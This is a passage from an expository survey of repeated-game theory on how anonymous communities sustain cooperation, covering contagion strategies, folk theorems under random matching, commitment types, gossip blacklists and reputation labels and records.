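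The population is infinite, and in each period newcomers replace a fraction 1 − γ of its members. Under what Fudenberg and Wolitzky call tolerant contagion, newcomers start as cooperators. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a defector for life with probability φ, as determined by a random draw that later partners can also see. Two cooperators who meet cooperate, while any match involving a defector ends in mutual defection and therefore in failure. Innocent players can thus become defectors just by meeting one.

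Let μ be the share of cooperators. A match produces cooperation if both partners are cooperators, so the average payoff is μ². The lowest φ that deters cheating satisfies

γpφμ² = (1 − γ)g.

For μ to stay constant, newcomers must replace the cooperators who turn into defectors:

(1 − γ)(1 − μ) = γφμ(1 − pμ).

Eliminating φ gives pμ(1 − μ) = g(1 − pμ), and the larger solution for μ is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p].

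If p is below 4g/(1 + g)², the equation has no solution and cooperation is impossible. The same is true whenever g exceeds 1, however little noise there is.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that no "coordination-proof" equilibrium does better. In such an equilibrium, two partners never play their match one way when both would do better playing it another way that each would also be willing to follow. Players who live long enough can reach this maximum. The table compares it, for g = 0.2, with 1 − g(1 − p)/p, the best a fixed pair can do under the same noise. In the last column, players can refuse a match without getting a failure on their record.

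| Chance that mutual cooperation succeeds (p) | Community | Fixed pair | Community where players can refuse a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Noise does more harm in a community than in a fixed pair because it also hurts people who later meet the two players it first affects. A larger temptation g also increases the harm, because it requires more punishment after each failure. The option to refuse a match removes the contagion, since a cooperator who meets a defector can leave and keep a clean record. Some loss remains because cooperators still spend some periods without a willing partner.

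Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings, such as exchanging advice or job tips, if dealing with many people has some advantage of its own. They think riskier business is better suited to lasting partnerships. Their reasoning assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of cooperation as the stakes rise. This assumption is standard in the theory, but they know of no direct evidence for it.

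The gap between communities and pairs also depends on requiring equilibria to be coordination-proof. Suppose cooperators kept cooperating with defectors, and players defected only when two defectors met. Innocent players would then no longer get a bad record from their partners, and Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that for small g the community could do as well as a fixed pair. But two defectors who met would both be better off cooperating, and each would be willing to if the other did, so the scheme works only if they never agree to cooperate.

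## Folk theorems for anonymous players in games other than the prisoner's dilemma

Kandori's contagion and Ellison's milder version both rely on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a victim gains by defecting against an honest partner. In many other games, punishing an honest stranger immediately lowers the punisher's payoff, so contagion can fail.

### Why a cheated buyer keeps buying

*Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) illustrates the problem with a market of M sellers and M buyers. Each period every seller meets a random buyer, and neither recognizes the other. The seller chooses high or low effort, and the buyer, who can't see the effort in advance, chooses whether to buy the premium product or only a basic one. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

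| | Buys premium | Buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Low effort** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low effort earns the seller 1 more whatever the buyer does. The buyer prefers the premium product if the seller chooses high effort and the basic one otherwise. In a single meeting, the seller therefore chooses low effort, the buyer buys the basic product, and both get 0.

Suppose the players in this market use contagion strategies, so after any bad experience a seller slacks forever and a buyer buys basic forever. One of the ten sellers slacks in period 1. His victim has to assume that nobody else deviated, so the next seller she meets will be honest with probability 0.9. Buying premium then gives her 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average, while buying basic gives her 0.9. Punishing therefore lowers her immediate payoff by 0.8. It may also turn an honest seller into one who slacks,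 which is bad for her later.

So she keeps buying premium, and a seller who foresees this will cheat. Deb and González-Díaz prove that with more than two sellers, contagion can't support honest trade in a sequential equilibrium, however patient the players are. Ellison's amnesty doesn't help either, since it reduces only what a player loses in the future by punishing.

The game is very close to a prisoner's dilemma, and would be one if a buyer who bought basic from a hard-working seller got 3 instead of 1. As it stands, buying basic is better for her today only if she thinks more than half of the sellers are slacking. Punishment is therefore credible only if a cheated buyer has some reason to believe this.

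### Delaying the punishment

Deb and González-Díaz do this by letting the trouble spread before anyone reacts to it. Everyone knows the timetable:

1. *Trust-building phase.* Sellers work hard and buyers buy premium. A buyer who receives low effort carries on as if nothing had happened until the phase ends, and only then switches to basic.
2. *Middle phase.* Sellers slack, but buyers still buy premium.
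3. *Long-run phase.* Sellers work hard and buyers buy premium forever.

From the middle phase on, anyone who meets a deviation starts punishing immediately and never stops.

If a seller slacks in period 1, his victim will start punishing when the trust-building phase ends, whatever the seller does in the meantime, so he may as well keep slacking and collect the extra profit. If the phase is long, he will cheat almost every buyer before it ends. With 20 buyers and 200 periods, the chance that he misses even one buyer is below 0.1 percent.

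A buyer who has received low effort believes that the cheating began in period 1, that nearly all the other buyers have also met the cheater, and that they will all switch to basic when she does. In the middle phase, switching also benefits her immediately, because sellers are exerting low effort anyway and she gets 0 instead of −1. A buyer who has seen nothing wrong forgoes this gain to protect the long-run phase, but a cheated buyer thinks that phase is already lost.

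The middle phase is needed mainly for the case where a buyer has received low effort in all 200 periods. She then knows that she met the same seller every time and that no other buyer has been cheated. Given that he cheated her in period 1, the odds of this are about 1 in 10²⁵⁹, but in a sequential equilibrium her plan must be optimal even then. The seller doesn't know that he kept meeting her, so he believes he has cheated everyone and will go on slacking in the long-run phase. She therefore expects a collapse whatever she does, and a long enough middle phase makes it optimal for her to take the gains from buying basic first.

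These strategies require patient players. A seller who cheats throughout a 200-period trust-building phase earns 1 extra per period and loses about 2 per period afterwards. If the middle phase is short, deterring him requires a δ of at least about 0.994. A longer trust-building phase makes the buyers' beliefs more secure but gives the cheater more time to profit.

The method works for a large class of two-player games. The game must have an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating alone, and a pair of actions from which exactly one side wants to deviate. The players can then get close to any payoffs in a certain set, all of which are better for both sides than the equilibrium payoffs. In the market above, the set contains only equal payoffs between 0 and 2. The same strategies work for every δ above some threshold, so players needn't be equally patient.

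Unusually, the group must not be too small. A buyer who has just been cheated keeps buying premium during the trust-building phase because she is unlikely to meet the cheater again. In *Enforcing Social Norms*, an earlier version of the paper, Deb and González-Díaz (2014) suggested that communities of around twenty should be large enough in most games.

The weak point is the belief that cheating began in period 1. A buyer who has traded happily for 10,000 periods and then receives low effort must conclude that it began then and that she was lucky not to encounter it sooner. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief if early mistakes are infinitely more likely than late ones. Deb and González-Díaz note that any sufficiently early start would do, and that they chose period 1 for convenience. But the argument fails if players make mistakes at the same rate in every period. It also requires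 everyone to know when the game began, which is hard to reconcile with a market that people keep joining.

### Names that anyone could fake

Cooperation becomes possible in more games if partners can tell each other their names. In *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, Deb (2020) lets both players announce a name before each match. Nobody can check the names, so a cheater could give someone else's.

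The solution is a kind of password. Suppose Jack belongs to one community and Jill to the other. They divide their meetings into blocks, and their actions in the second meeting of each block depend on what happened in the first. Because they choose their actions in the first meeting partly at random, no third person knows the right actions for the second. An impostor who calls himself Jack may meet Jill when a password is due and get it wrong.

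Jill then knows that someone has lied, but not who. She punishes every member of Jack's community, each at the start of her next block with that member's name. Deb calls this community responsibility. The punishment doesn't spread, because only Jill carries it out.

Jill must also be willing to punish, and she is because punishing doesn't lower her payoff. At the start of every block she has two plans, one good for her partner and one bad, and the equilibrium makes her indifferent between them. She chooses between them at random even when nothing has gone wrong, so her partners can't tell a punishment from a bad plan chosen by chance and have no reason to retaliate.

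With names, sufficiently patient players can reach essentially the same range of payoffs as in the standard folk theorem. Deb's proof covers any two-player game in which the two sides' payoffs can vary independently, but all members of a community get the same payoff in the equilibria it constructs.

### The full theorem, without names

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a folk theorem for players who only remember their own matches and count periods. The players don't need to know their partners' names, and they don't need messages, records or a public random number. The theorem applies to any even number of players from four up, and some pairings can be more likely than others as long as every pairing can occur. Its only condition on payoffs is that the players' average payoffs can vary independently, which is true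 of almost all games.

Under these conditions, patient players can achieve the same payoffs as if everybody saw every action and knew who took it. These payoffs can be very unequal. In a prisoner's dilemma with ten players and l = 0.5, for example, five players could defect almost all the time while the other five almost always cooperate, because the cooperators would still average about 0.17 per period and could guarantee themselves only 0 by defecting.

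Contagion can't produce such outcomes, because it punishes everybody together. To hold individuals to different rules, the group has to notice when a particular person breaks his rule. Wolitzky illustrates this with a block of periods in which one player is supposed to defect and all the others are supposed to cooperate. If Ann is the designated defector and defects for 900 periods in a group of ten, each of the others meets a defection about 100 times. If Bob also defects, the remaining eight each meet one about 200 times. Chance alone rarely moves these counts by more than 30 or 40, so the players can tell two defectors from one.

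But the counts don't show that Bob was the second defector, and they may miss someone who cheats only now and then. In the proof, players therefore pool what they did and saw. Deb and colleagues show that the pooled observations of all the other players always identify a player's action.

Suppose that, among four players, Ann cheats Bob while Carol and Dave cooperate with each other. Bob, Carol and Dave all cooperated, but one of them saw a defection. Exactly one other player sees each player's action, so the defection must have been Ann's. Now suppose that Ann and Bob defect against each other while Carol and Dave cooperate. Bob, Carol and Dave together played one defection and two cooperations and saw the same, so Ann must have seen the same action she played. When a player sees the same action she played, so does her partner. Bob is the only one of the three who both played and saw defection,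 so Ann must have been his partner and defected too.

The players cannot talk, so they share these observations through their actions in the game. To send one binary digit, a player defects during either the first or the second half of an agreed stretch, while everyone else cooperates. The halves are long enough that everybody almost certainly meets the sender.

Reporting every period this way would take up most of the game. Each player therefore has a monitor, who picks one past period at random after a long stretch of ordinary play. Everyone then reports what they did and saw in that period. Nobody knows in advance which period the monitor will pick, so a deviation in any period could be punished. If the reports reveal a deviation, the whole group punishes for the rest of the block, and in the next block the monitor lowers the deviator's payoff without lowering anyone else's.

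Players might also try to corrupt the messages. Someone who meets the sender in every period of a message can infer that nobody else has received it, and might exploit this. To prevent such exploitation, some players occasionally send noise deliberately. A player who sees a strange pattern then suspects noise, and when there was noise, the equilibrium makes each player's payoff independent of what the others understood.

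### Whether anyone could play this way

It is hard to imagine a real crowd following such a scheme, because everyone would have to know the same timetable and code, and each player would need a number so that the group knows whose turn it is to report and who monitors whom. A society that could arrange all this could probably keep some records too.

Deb and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs a very high δ relative to the size of the population. With four players and two actions, for example, the bounds in their proof make each stretch of ordinary play last more than a trillion trillion periods. A much shorter scheme may exist, because the proof only needs to show that some length works.

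In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) proved that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how others behave can upset it. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's strategy is optimal whatever the others have privately seen. The construction of Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky is belief-free only at the start of each block, so Heller's theorem doesn't cover it directly. But it also relies in places on players being indifferent, which leaves them no strong reason to follow their strategies.

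Simpler strategies are enough if players accept a nearly best response. Deb, González-Díaz and Renault (2016), in *Uniform folk theorems in repeated anonymous random matching games*, prove folk theorems for general games on this weaker standard. In their two-community result, players divide time into ever longer blocks. Anyone who meets a deviation punishes until the end of the block, and then everybody starts afresh. A mistake therefore does no permanent damage, and players can differ in patience without knowing how patient the others are. In a 2013 version of the paper, Deb and colleagues defend the weaker standard by arguing that people seldom abandon a social norm for a small gain.

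A buyer cheated early in a block can give up nearly a whole block of good trade by punishing. This loss counts as minor only because the theory averages payoffs over an unlimited future, in which one block hardly matters, but a real buyer would probably notice it.

The exact theorem is still useful for judging claims about institutions. Economists often study money, merchant guilds and rating systems by asking what anonymous strangers could achieve without them. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that a fixed group of sufficiently patient players could achieve the same payoffs without such institutions, so the case for them must rest on something else, such as impatience or the need for simpler and more robust ways to cooperate. The theorem is a good reason to reject any argument that anonymity alone makes cooperation impossible, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation in an actual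 crowd. Wolitzky later wrote that these results may strike readers as "too good to be true".

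## A few players who never cooperate, and what gossip can restore

The folk theorem for anonymous players assumes that everyone is rational and that everyone knows it. But a large population probably includes someone who defects whatever the consequences. Theorists call a player who always takes the same action a commitment type, and the commitment types in this section always defect.

One player who never cooperates (a "commitment type") is enough to make contagion strategies fail among patient players. If each of 1,000 players independently has a 1 percent chance of being a commitment type, the chance that the group contains none is about 1 in 23,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky took up Ellison's warning that in large populations the assumption of universal rationality may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible".

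They proved that no other strategy solves the problem for anonymous players. Suppose each player is independently a commitment type with fixed probability z. As the population grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0, the payoff from mutual defection. This is true for any z above 0 and at every discount factor.

### Why one more defector makes little difference

Take 1,000 players with z = 0.01 and g = l = 1. To make cooperation as easy as possible, suppose a public counter shows how many players always defect. The group has to decide how many defectors it will tolerate before everyone stops cooperating.

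Ann, a rational player, considers defecting in every period. If n of the other players are commitment types, the counter shows n + 1, and the group behaves as if she were a commitment type too.

Suppose the group tolerates ten defectors. There is a 13 percent chance that exactly ten of the others are commitment types, in which case Ann's defection tips the group into mutual defection and costs her about 1 per period. But there is a 46 percent chance that nine or fewer are, and then the group keeps cooperating and she earns on average 1 more per period than she would by cooperating. So she defects, and every other rational player has the same reason to.

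The group can deter her only if it tolerates no more than five defectors. But there are usually more than five commitment types, so rational players could cooperate only about 7 percent of the time.

The general proof covers every strategy the players might use:

1. If Ann always defects, she earns what a commitment type would earn in a population with one more commitment type than there really is.
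2. Ann doesn't know how many there are. When n and n + 1 are about equally likely for every n, adding one hardly changes the odds of any outcome. She therefore earns almost as much as the commitment types already earn.
3. Commitment types do better than rational players. Whenever a rational player cooperates, a defector facing the same population earns more, by at least roughly the smaller of g and l.
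4. If rational players cooperated often, imitating a commitment type would therefore pay. In equilibrium it can't, so rational players must almost always defect.

The size of the effect depends on a number Δ, the most by which one extra defector can change the probability of any event that depends on how many there are. When players' types are independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of commitment types among the other players. An earlier working paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), shows that the average payoff of rational players is at most

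Δ(1 + g)/min(g, l).

In the example, Δ is 0.126, so the average payoff can't exceed 0.25. With a million players, Δ falls to 0.004 and the average payoff can't exceed 0.008. Greater patience can't raise this limit, because the formula doesn't include the discount factor δ.

The result also allows some pairs to meet somewhat more often than others. With g = l = 1, the most likely pair can meet up to about 1.4 times as often as the least likely. If matching is more uneven than that, a cooperator who mostly meets other cooperators could earn more than a defector who mostly meets defectors, and the third step would fail.

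### When the number of defectors is predictable

Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of commitment types smooth if Δ goes to 0 as the population grows. Independent types with a fixed z satisfy this condition. The proof depends on the *number* of commitment types, which becomes harder to guess as N grows, even though their *share* is very predictable in a large population.

If everybody knew that exactly ten of the 1,000 players were commitment types, an eleventh defector would reveal that someone was imitating them. The 2020 working paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that patient players could then cooperate almost fully. With g = l = 1, they would average a payoff of about 0.98, losing only when matched with the ten defectors. Knowing only that the number of commitment types is even would also be enough, because one imitator would make the number of defectors odd.

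Smoothness also fails if the expected number of commitment types stays fixed while the population grows. If the expected number is one, there is a 37 percent chance that there are none, so patient players who use contagion strategies get an average payoff of about 0.37. If the expected number is 100, Δ falls to 0.04.

For a group of a given size, the theorem is restrictive only if the expected number of commitment types, zN, is fairly large. If z were 1 in 100,000 in a group of 1,000, there would be a 99 percent chance that everyone was rational, and the theorem would rule out very little.

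### Splitting into smaller groups

A population can reduce the risk by dividing into groups that deal only among themselves, but people then give up worthwhile trades with outsiders.

Suppose each member of a group of N players finds N worthwhile deals a year, and patient players use contagion strategies. If each player is independently a commitment type with probability z, the group contains no commitment types with probability (1 − z)^N, and cooperation lasts only in that case. The average yearly payoff is therefore N(1 − z)^N, which is largest when N is about 1/z.

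With z = 0.01, the best group size is about 100, which yields an average of 37 a year. Groups of 20 average 16 because they have fewer deals to make. Groups of 500 average 3 because nearly all of them contain a commitment type. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that better strategies would raise the best size to (1 + g)/min(g, l) times 1/z, or about 200 if g = l = 1.

In this model, even perfectly patient players do better in small groups, and only a lower z makes larger groups worthwhile. Economists usually explain why people trust only those close to them by saying that more distant partners meet too rarely, which would imply that patient enough players could trust everyone.

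This solution is not very satisfying, because even at the best group size, 63 percent of groups contain a commitment type and eventually stop cooperating. The calculation also assumes that members of a group of 100 stay anonymous to one another, but people who dealt with the same 99 others for years would surely learn to tell them apart.

### Players who recognize their partners

Wolitzky regards anonymous matching as a theoretical benchmark, because people can usually recognize and remember those they deal with. If they can, commitment types barely weaken the partner-by-partner threat, because each one exploits an honest player once and nobody else has to suffer for it.

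At a first meeting, Ann doesn't know whether Bob is a commitment type. If he is rational, cheating him gains her g but ends their future cooperation. If he is a commitment type, defecting saves her l. She cooperates if

(1 − z)g + zl ≤ (1 − z)δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)].

When z = 0, this condition is the same as when everyone is rational. With 1,000 players and g = l = 1, increasing z from 0 to 0.01 raises the required δ only from 0.99900 to 0.99901.

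Any two particular players still rarely meet. Players look about 1/(1 − δ) periods ahead, so unless (1 − δ)N is small, they meet too rarely for the victim alone to deter cheating, and someone else has to punish the cheater.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that, without some further way to communicate, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium again goes to 0 as (1 − δ)N goes to infinity.

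Commitment types make it useless to punish everybody together, so the group has to punish individuals. To do that, a player needs to know something about each of the other N − 1 players, but each period he learns only whether one partner cooperated, which is one bit of information.

A player could try to make each bit reflect the conduct of many people. If one bit worked like a majority vote by all N players, each player would influence it with probability about 1/√N. With k bits, the group could hold k separate votes in smaller constituencies, raising each player's influence to about √(k/N). Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no scheme gives players more influence on average, up to a constant factor.

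After 100 periods a player has seen 100 partners' actions and taken 100 of his own. These 200 bits give an influence of roughly 1 percent in a population of a million, so Ann's conduct toward Bob hardly affects how a stranger treats her. Her record matters much to other people only after a number of periods comparable to N, and when (1 − δ)N is large she doesn't care about anything that far off.

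As Sugaya and Wolitzky note in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, after one period of play the population collectively has enough information to identify the commitment types, since somebody has met each of them. But each player knows about only one partner.

The theorem is weaker for populations of moderate size. With g = l = 1 and z = 0.01, the inequalities in the proof limit the average payoff to about 47/√[(1 − δ)N], which is below 0.1 only when (1 − δ)N exceeds roughly 220,000. Cooperation may well fail at much smaller values, but the proof doesn't show it.

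Extra information helps only if there is a lot of it. If every player also receives K bits of news per period, cooperation still fails when (1 − δ)N/K goes to infinity. For instance, seeing the last action of each of five random strangers makes no difference in the limit. The theorem doesn't cover news about the person one is about to meet, which is much more useful.

In some activities, being able to recognize commitment types may not help at all. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2023) extends the negative result to games in which these types can secure more than the average payoff even when other players can single them out. One example is voluntary contribution to a public good, where someone who never contributes still enjoys what the others provide. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players who recognize a commitment type can stop cooperating with him.

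### Sharing blacklists

Sugaya and Wolitzky propose a simple form of gossip for settings where partners can talk before they act. Each player keeps a blacklist of people believed to have defected against a rational player. When two players meet, they share their lists and add any new names to their own. Each then cooperates unless the partner is on their own list.

If Ann cheats Bob, she can keep quiet about it, but she can't stop him from telling his next partner. Bob and that partner then tell others, and the news spreads about as fast as defection does under contagion. Even in a population of a million, about 98 percent know after 22 further periods.

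Gossip has an advantage over contagion because people also learn *who* cheated, so they can go on cooperating with everyone else. One message can carry news about the whole population, whereas an action carries only one bit of information.

With blacklists, rational players can always cooperate with one another in an approximate equilibrium as long as (1 − δ) log N goes to 0. In such an equilibrium, no player can raise his average payoff by more than an arbitrarily small amount. No form of person-to-person gossip could do much better, since at most 2^t people can have heard about an event after t periods.

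The table compares the conditions. The last two columns show the number of periods that the players' horizon, 1/(1 − δ), must greatly exceed, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

| Setting | When players can sustain cooperation | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, all rational | (1 − δ) log N → 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Anonymous, with commitment types | At no δ, once N is large enough | – | – |
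| Partners recognize each other, with commitment types | (1 − δ)N → 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, with gossip | (1 − δ) log N → 0 | 10 | 20 |

These limit conditions leave out constants such as the temptation g, so the numbers are not exact thresholds. If g = 1 and commitment types are rare enough to ignore, gossip deters cheating at about the same δ as contagion, which is 0.93 among 1,000 players (a horizon of about 14 periods) and 0.965 among a million (about 29 periods). Still, the difference between the last two rows is large. With one deal a day, a million periods is about 2,700 years and 20 periods is less than three weeks.

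Sugaya and Wolitzky show that players can gossip and trade in separate meetings, with different partners, as long as they do both often enough. If a million people each traded once a month but talked to someone every day, nearly everyone would know about a cheater before the next trade.

### What gossip requires

The simple blacklist is only an approximate equilibrium because of a very unlikely case. If Ann hears about so many defectors that she believes Bob is the only other rational player left, she should cheat him even though he isn't on her list, because they will hardly ever meet again. Other players may still worry that their partners have reached such a conclusion, or that their partners suspect them of having done so, and cooperation could unravel.

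Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact sequential equilibrium, under the same condition on δ and N. All rational players cooperate in the first period, then use gossip to work out how many did, and keep cooperating only if there were enough. Each piece of news comes with the names of everyone who passed it on, so players can disregard what reached them through the person it concerns. Someone who wrongly concludes that there are too few rational players can defect without punishment, because the others later learn through gossip that it was an honest mistake. It is hard to imagine people following these rules, and Sugaya and Wolitzky say that nobody should take them as a description of real behavior.

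The blacklists can become very long. With z = 0.01, a blacklist has about ten names in a group of 1,000 but about 10,000 in a population of a million, which would take nearly three hours to read out at one name per second. Shorter messages would bring back the earlier problem, because K bits per meeting are not enough when N/K is very large compared with the players' horizon.

People must also be willing to tell the truth. In the blacklist model they have no reason to lie, because a player's reports about others don't affect his own payoff. But Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, traders report cheaters truthfully only if the volume of trade is low. When only one side is tempted, the need for truthful reports doesn't limit trade. This is an argument for having one side move first, as when a buyer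 pays before the seller ships the goods.

The strategies in the blacklist model are also not designed to withstand malicious gossip. The model's commitment types cheat, but they don't slander honest players. A few people who blacklisted others at random could do a lot of damage, since their victims' names would spread as fast as those of real cheaters.

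## Labels and records: what a partner's history must show

Blacklists let people punish only the cheater, but every player has to keep track of the whole list. If partners can see each other's labels, a player only needs to know his current partner's label. Most models assume that somebody keeps these labels accurately and that nobody can get rid of a bad one.

### Good and bad players

Suppose everyone starts with a good label. Two good players cooperate when matched, but if either player is bad, both defect. Anyone who breaks this rule is labeled bad from then on.

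If Ann cheats Bob, every later partner sees her bad label and defects. She faces the same choice as in a fixed pair, so cheating doesn't pay if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Population size doesn't matter, because Ann's next partner sees the label whoever that partner is. With g = 1 the threshold is 0.5 even in a market of 147 million, where contagion requires 0.974.

When Carol meets Ann later, she earns 0 and stays good if she defects, but loses l and her good label if she cooperates. She therefore punishes Ann however small l is, and she goes on cooperating with everyone else. Bob also stays good, because Ann's label was still good when he cooperated with her.

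Labels also remove most of the damage that commitment types do. Once such a player has cheated someone, later partners see the bad label and expect cheating. If a share b of the population is bad, a good label is worth only 1 − b per period, and the condition becomes g ≤ (1 − b)δ/(1 − δ). With g = 1, a bad share of b = 0.01 raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.503.

Permanent labels still do badly with accidents because nearly everyone eventually gets a bad label, though this happens slowly. If 1,000 players each slip once in 100,000 moves, half of them still have good labels after about 69,000 periods, whereas permanent contagion would typically have ended cooperation after little more than 100.

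### Labels that expire

Kandori's second main result in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* is a folk theorem for players with labels, which shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if it revises the labels systematically. According to Dal Bó's *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (2007), the theorem covers two groups whose members meet each other, with equal payoffs within each group. It also restricts the game, because punishments hurt only deviators and the other players need an immediate reason to carry them out.

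Dal Bó proves a similar theorem for a single population, where each player's label counts the periods of punishment they have left to serve. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating sets a player's label to T. During the punishment, the cheater must cooperate with good players, who defect in return. Each period of compliance lowers the count by one, and any refusal resets it to T.

One period of punishment is often enough. Cheating gains g today and costs 1 + l tomorrow, because the cheater earns −l instead of 1. Refusing to accept the punishment saves l today but postpones it, which again costs 1 + l tomorrow. Players therefore neither cheat nor refuse if

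δ ≥ g/(1 + l) and δ ≥ l/(1 + l).

Both right-hand sides are below 1 in any prisoner's dilemma with g < 1 + l, so sufficiently patient players can use this rule. With g = 1 and l = 0.5, they need δ of at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 under permanent labels. But a slip disrupts only two matches, the one where it happens and the one where the player makes up for it. Good players also benefit from punishing, since it earns them 1 + g.

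Dal Bó gives an example from a surfing magazine. At some summer camps, the surfer who had cut in on too many waves had to wear a pink jersey the next day, and everyone else was free to cut in on him.

*Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) applies the same idea to an infinite population. Each player has a status, and a norm specifies what two players should do given their statuses and how each status then changes. The paper also proves a folk theorem, but with a weaker equilibrium concept that doesn't require players to carry out every threat. The proof relies on permanent punishment, so it doesn't allow for noise.

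These theorems also apply to unfair norms. Dal Bó describes a society of ten players who don't differ in any relevant way, with g = 1 and l = 0.5. One player always defects, three cooperate only with one another and with that player, and the remaining six always cooperate. Average payoffs per period are 2 for the first player, 1.5 for each of the three and 1/3 for each of the six. Because even the lowest group gets more than 0, patient players can sustain this caste system by punishing anyone who departs from it.

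### When a record shows only the player's own actions

The good/bad rule needs some context, because a defection can be cheating or punishment. A first-order record doesn't show which it was, because it lists what Ann did but not what her partners did in the same matches.

Let R be the value today of the better treatment Ann can expect later if her record shows cooperation instead of defection. With a first-order record, R can't depend on whom she is facing now. To cooperate with an honest partner she must give up g, so R must be at least g. To punish a cheater, she must prefer defecting to paying l for a better record, so R can be at most l. Both are possible only if

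g ≤ R ≤ l.

Take g = 1 and l = 0.5. Ann would cooperate with honest partners for a reward of at least 1, but she would then cooperate with known cheaters too, since she gives up only 0.5 by doing so. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, a reward of 1 is enough for her to give up 0.5 by cooperating with honest partners, but not to give up 2 by cooperating with cheaters.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that if g ≥ l, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by choosing any other action. If players with a given record strictly prefer to cooperate with cooperators, their reward for cooperating exceeds g and therefore l, so they also cooperate with defectors. Every player therefore cooperates or defects regardless of the partner's record. Since nobody responds to Ann's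 record, she has no reason to keep it clean.

The activity determines which case applies. Clark and colleagues note that g > l typically holds when two firms are tempted to overproduce, while g < l holds when two firms are tempted to undercut each other and the lower price is more than half the higher one.

When g < l, Takahashi shows that full cooperation can be a strict equilibrium. Suppose two players cooperate only if neither has a defection on record. A clean record is then worth R = δ/(1 − δ), and the equilibrium is strict if R lies between g and l. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, this requires δ between 1/3 and 2/3. At δ = 0.95, players value a clean record too much to punish anyone, since punishing would spoil it. Ellison's method of splitting the periods into separate games solves this problem with any number of games from 8 to 21.

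Takahashi also constructs equilibria that work for any g and l, by making players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9. Everyone cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time, and cooperates with probability 4/9 if the partner defected. Ann gains 1 today by defecting, but this lowers the probability that her next partner cooperates from 1 to 4/9. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 to her, so she loses 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1. She is therefore indifferent and has no reason to deviate from the equilibrium.

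When g and l differ, the temptation to defect depends on how likely the current partner is to cooperate. In Takahashi's equilibria, players ignore their own past, so the chance that Ann's partner cooperates depends only on Ann's record. Later partners can see that record, work out how tempted she was, and treat her accordingly.

This approach gives players no positive reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result fails if looking up a record costs anything at all, because an indifferent player has no reason to pay for it. Awaya restores a folk theorem by letting partners talk.

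### A small sample of the past

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that Takahashi's equilibrium, which relies on indifferent players, also breaks down when a few people in the population follow fixed strategies. In their model, each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. At least one of the fixed strategies mixes cooperation and defection, so defections in the sample help a player predict what the partner will do next.

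If g > l, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives. A player gains more by defecting against someone who will probably cooperate than against someone who will probably defect. A player who always defects leads partners to expect defection, so they are more inclined to cooperate and he does better than anyone who cooperates. This result assumes that players respond only to the sample they see. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

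If g < l and players see at least two past actions, cooperation is possible. Players cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, they defect with some probability between 0 and 1. Heller and Mohlin show that this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation in their model.

They then vary what players see about each sampled match. The last three columns of the table apply their conditions to particular payoffs.

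| What a player sees | Cooperation possible if | g = 1, l = 0.5 | g = 0.6, l = 0.5 | g = 2, l = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's action in one match | g < l and g ≤ 1 | No | No | No |
| The partner's action in two or more matches | g < l | No | No | Yes |
| Whether there was any defection in the match | g < (1 + l)/2 | No | Yes | No |
| Both players' actions | g < (1 + l)/2 | No | Yes | No |
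| The partner's action, but only if the opponent cooperated | Always | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row describes disputes in which each side blames the other and outsiders can't tell who is right. A defection then damages both the cheater's record and the victim's. To deter defection, the damage to the cheater's record must cause about g/(1 + l) later defections, since each one lowers the cheater's payoff by 1 + l. The victim's record looks the same, so it causes just as many. If g/(1 + l) is above one half, each defection leads to more than one other, and cooperation collapses.

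In the last column, seeing both players' actions is worse than seeing only the partner's. A match in which both defected makes Bob look especially likely to defect again, because his opponent may have defected in response to bad news about him. Players therefore punish him most for mutual defections, which are the ones they should excuse. The record in the last row avoids this problem by omitting what players do to defectors, so punishing a defector never harms a player's reputation.

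### Records with mistakes in them

Noise makes first-order records less effective even when g < l. Cooperators who defect against bad players damage their own records, so bad records spread. Wolitzky notes that in a fixed population playing Takahashi's strict equilibrium, everyone eventually defects.

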